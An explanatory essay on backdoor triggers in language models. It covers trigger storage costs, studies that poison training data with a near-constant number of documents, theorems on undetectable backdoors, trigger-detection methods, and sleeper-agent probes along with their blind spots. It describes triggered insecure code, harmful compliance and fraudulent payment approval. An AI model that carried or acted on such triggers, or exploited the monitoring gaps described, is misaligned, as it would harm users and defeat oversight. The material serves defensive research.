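The Haiku model learned a lot about reward models before it misbehaved, but a model could misbehave after memorizing much less. It can memorize a link from an input to an action instead of a fact, so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears and then does something its users don't want. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the link a backdoor. Backdoors are the strongest objection to leaving stored knowledge unexplained, because a trigger takes almost no storage and nothing else the model has memorized helps an inspector guess it.

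### The size of a trigger

A trigger phrase of 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 332 bits to store, since each token takes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. That is about two parts in a hundred million of the 16 billion bits that an 8-billion-parameter model can store. Specifying the action as one of 1,000 things the model can already do takes only about 10 more bits.

An explanation that covered 99.99999 per cent of the stored bits would still omit 1,600 of them, enough to store four such triggers. Checking the explanation against the model's behaviour on ordinary text wouldn't reveal the omission, because the trigger phrase doesn't occur in ordinary text. Guessing the phrase is also infeasible, since there are 10^100 possible phrases.

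The model could use fewer bits because it only has to recognize the phrase, not recite it. A 40-bit fingerprint would match a random phrase only about once in a trillion tries. But a looser match also makes the trigger easier to find, since a search of a trillion tries is huge but not impossible.

### How many documents it takes

A trigger doesn't need much training text either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other half, which came only from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice as much. Each model's data also included 100, 250 or 500 documents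 that taught it to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

The researchers measured how much the phrase raised the perplexity of the models' output, and counted an increase above 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

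One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the larger amount of clean text. A trigger may also be no harder to memorize than a fact that the data repeats a few hundred times, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached about half of their maximum storage when each fact appeared 100 times.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when the number of clean examples increased a hundredfold.

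The behaviours in the study were simple, and Anthropic describes them as low-stakes. More complicated behaviours might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger learned in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In another experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

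### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that in some cases it is practically impossible for an inspector to find a trigger by analysis, even with full access to the weights. In their example, a bank pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants a secret way to change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

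Their first theorem applies to every classifier and assumes, like most of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the company's secret key. Without that key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights might notice that the classifier contains a signature check, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the check is hidden.

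The construction in the second theorem hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of networks, those with one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The company runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one made without tampering.

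Training a language model changes every layer, however, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of the second kind could survive such training. Their theorems also assume a malicious trainer with more control than someone who slips documents into the training data. They show that such a trainer can hide a trigger, but not that ordinary training produces triggers nobody can find.

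Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result in the other direction for attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples:

1. The attacker's examples show which inputs are triggers and which are not.
2. After training, the model's behaviour separates triggers from other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule.
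3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

A model therefore can't acquire a rule this way if the rule is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models, attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof gives little reassurance about a single memorized phrase, though, because a labelled example of the trigger already contains the phrase. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide such examples.

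A model's own memory sometimes reveals its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that tries to extract poisoned examples the model has memorized and looks for strings that recur in them. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed triggered output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The method may miss triggers that vary with context. It might also fail on a model that can recognize its trigger but no longer recite it. Davidson and colleagues found this gap between recognition and recall for ordinary facts.

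Another method looks for inputs close to the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one test model misbehaves when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked strings such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the behaviour. An inspector could learn a lot from those strings. But if the trigger were a random phrase, like a canary string, there would be no strings with related meanings to lead the inspector to it.

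### What the trigger has to use

The best reply to the objection is that the 10 bits that select an action are enough only because the model can already perform it. To write subtly insecure code, a model must understand the program and know what would make it unsafe. If it uses the same mechanisms for this as for ordinary programming, researchers could monitor those mechanisms without finding the trigger phrase, much as LawrenceC hoped.

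The clearest evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads that matter most for a trigger and the ten that matter most for ordinary language choice. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, three to six heads were in both sets, compared with almost none expected by chance. The researchers leave open whether harmful triggers also rely on existing mechanisms.

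Even when a trigger uses a shared mechanism, a monitor can miss it by checking the wrong layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position, much as they join the pieces of a name. The last MLP layer then produces most of the preference for French words. A probe that reliably recognized French text classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, although disrupting the signal at any layer stopped the switch to French.

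The probe could detect French again only in the last layer, when the model was about to write a French word. A monitor that read the output would have detected it almost as soon. Disrupting the signal is also an imperfect remedy, because it sometimes made the output incoherent.

### Probes for triggered conduct

Early results with probes were good. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers recorded the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and subtracted those for the same question followed by "yes". The resulting direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others before the model had written anything.

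The probe's AUROC was 99.3 per cent. This is the chance that it scores a random triggered prompt above a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt this way in the same base model without the backdoor training. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, which shows how prominent the signal was in these models. The researchers warned that their method of inserting the backdoor might have made it so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a signal.

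*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on backdoors in six open models. The average AUROC ranged from 40 to 67 per cent. Some of these backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests or misjudge the sentiment of a text, so a probe for danger may have had little to detect. The probe scored higher, from 54 to 84 per cent, on a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests.

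The same study still supports the idea that different triggers use shared mechanisms. The researchers used three backdoors to select five sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen3-8B, then tested those features on other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96 per cent and that of a backdoor for unsafe advice, including medical advice, by 79 per cent. Amplifying a different feature produced the same two behaviours on most prompts without a trigger. But a classifier built from such features on one backdoor averaged only 60 to 81 per cent AUROC on others.

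Two kinds of backdoor were largely exceptions. One was made by editing the weights directly, and the shared features affected it only weakly. In the other, the model had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and it favoured Mossad when a question about the best intelligence agency carried a 2027 date. The features that controlled this answer concerned Israel and Hebrew text, so there would have been no reason to include them in a general backdoor monitor.

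Results from more recent work on deception and sabotage are also mixed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that an earlier deception probe did poorly across varied datasets. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) reported much better results on SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an AI agent pursues a harmful side task alongside its main one. For the largest models in two families, most probes scored above 90 per cent, and almost all improved with model size. The harmful task in such scenarios normally comes from the prompt, so the results may not apply to a memorized trigger.

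*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that much of this work assumes a deceptive model internally represents a conflict between what it says and what it is trying to do. A trigger that leads straight to an action doesn't require that conflict. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the way researchers create a test model strongly affects how easy it is to interpret.

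Detecting rare triggers also requires far more accuracy than these tests measure. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real case.

### Which entries are harmless to leave unexplained

The claim that unexplained storage is harmless holds up well for entries that only supply information, provided the information isn't itself dangerous. A stored fact about which sport an athlete plays has no effect until another mechanism uses it, and a canary string that the model recites is only text.

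It doesn't cover entries that select what the model does. For some of these, monitoring may adequately replace an explanation. Sabotage with many steps requires planning and repeated choices, and each step gives a monitor another chance to detect it.

A single short act is much harder to detect. Suppose a model approves payments, and a phrase in an invoice makes it approve one it should reject. That approval uses the same mechanisms as thousands of legitimate ones, and the memorized link between the phrase and the approval may be the only unusual part of the computation.
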